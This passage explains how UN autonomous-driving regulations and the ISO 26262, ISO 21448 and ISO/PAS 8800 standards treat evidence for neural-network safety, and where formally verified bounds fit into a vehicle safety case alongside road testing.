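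At the June session, the UN's vehicle forum also adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them is Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the working group said during the drafting that the texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel set of worldwide rules that also call for virtual, track and road testing. These descriptions don't mention formal proofs about networks, but a safety case can include many kinds of evidence.

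### Industry standards and the safety case

The main industry standards deal with different causes of danger. As Ghalan and colleagues explain, ISO 26262 concerns components that malfunction, and calls for a list of the ways each can fail. This is difficult for a network with hundreds of thousands of learned weights. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing is broken, such as a network misreading a shadow. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends the safety argument to AI components.

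Ghalan and colleagues describe machine-checked proofs as relevant to ISO 26262 for deterministic components, which would include the code for a steering limit. They don't mention any of the three standards requiring a proof about a neural network or giving specific credit for one. Such a proof therefore appears to be optional evidence whose weight depends on how well the manufacturer argues for it.

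That argument usually goes in a safety case, a structured explanation of why a system is safe enough. Jackson and colleagues describe it as a chain in which every link needs its own justification. Some links can be proved mathematically, while others, such as the properties of sensors and the road, depend on measurement and expert inspection. For a lane-keeping network, the verified bound is one link and each of the five assumptions is another. A manufacturer could support the assumptions by comparing real and modelled images, checking the deployed software bit for bit, measuring steering delay, and studying how drivers respond.

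Road testing alone can hardly replace such an argument. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is lower than human drivers', and add that any change to the code invalidates this evidence. Changing the weights also invalidates a proof, but a developer can rerun the verifier, which took a few minutes for each condition in the CARLA study.

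Ghalan and colleagues also point out that a certificate like theirs doesn't mean anybody has approved a vehicle for the road.
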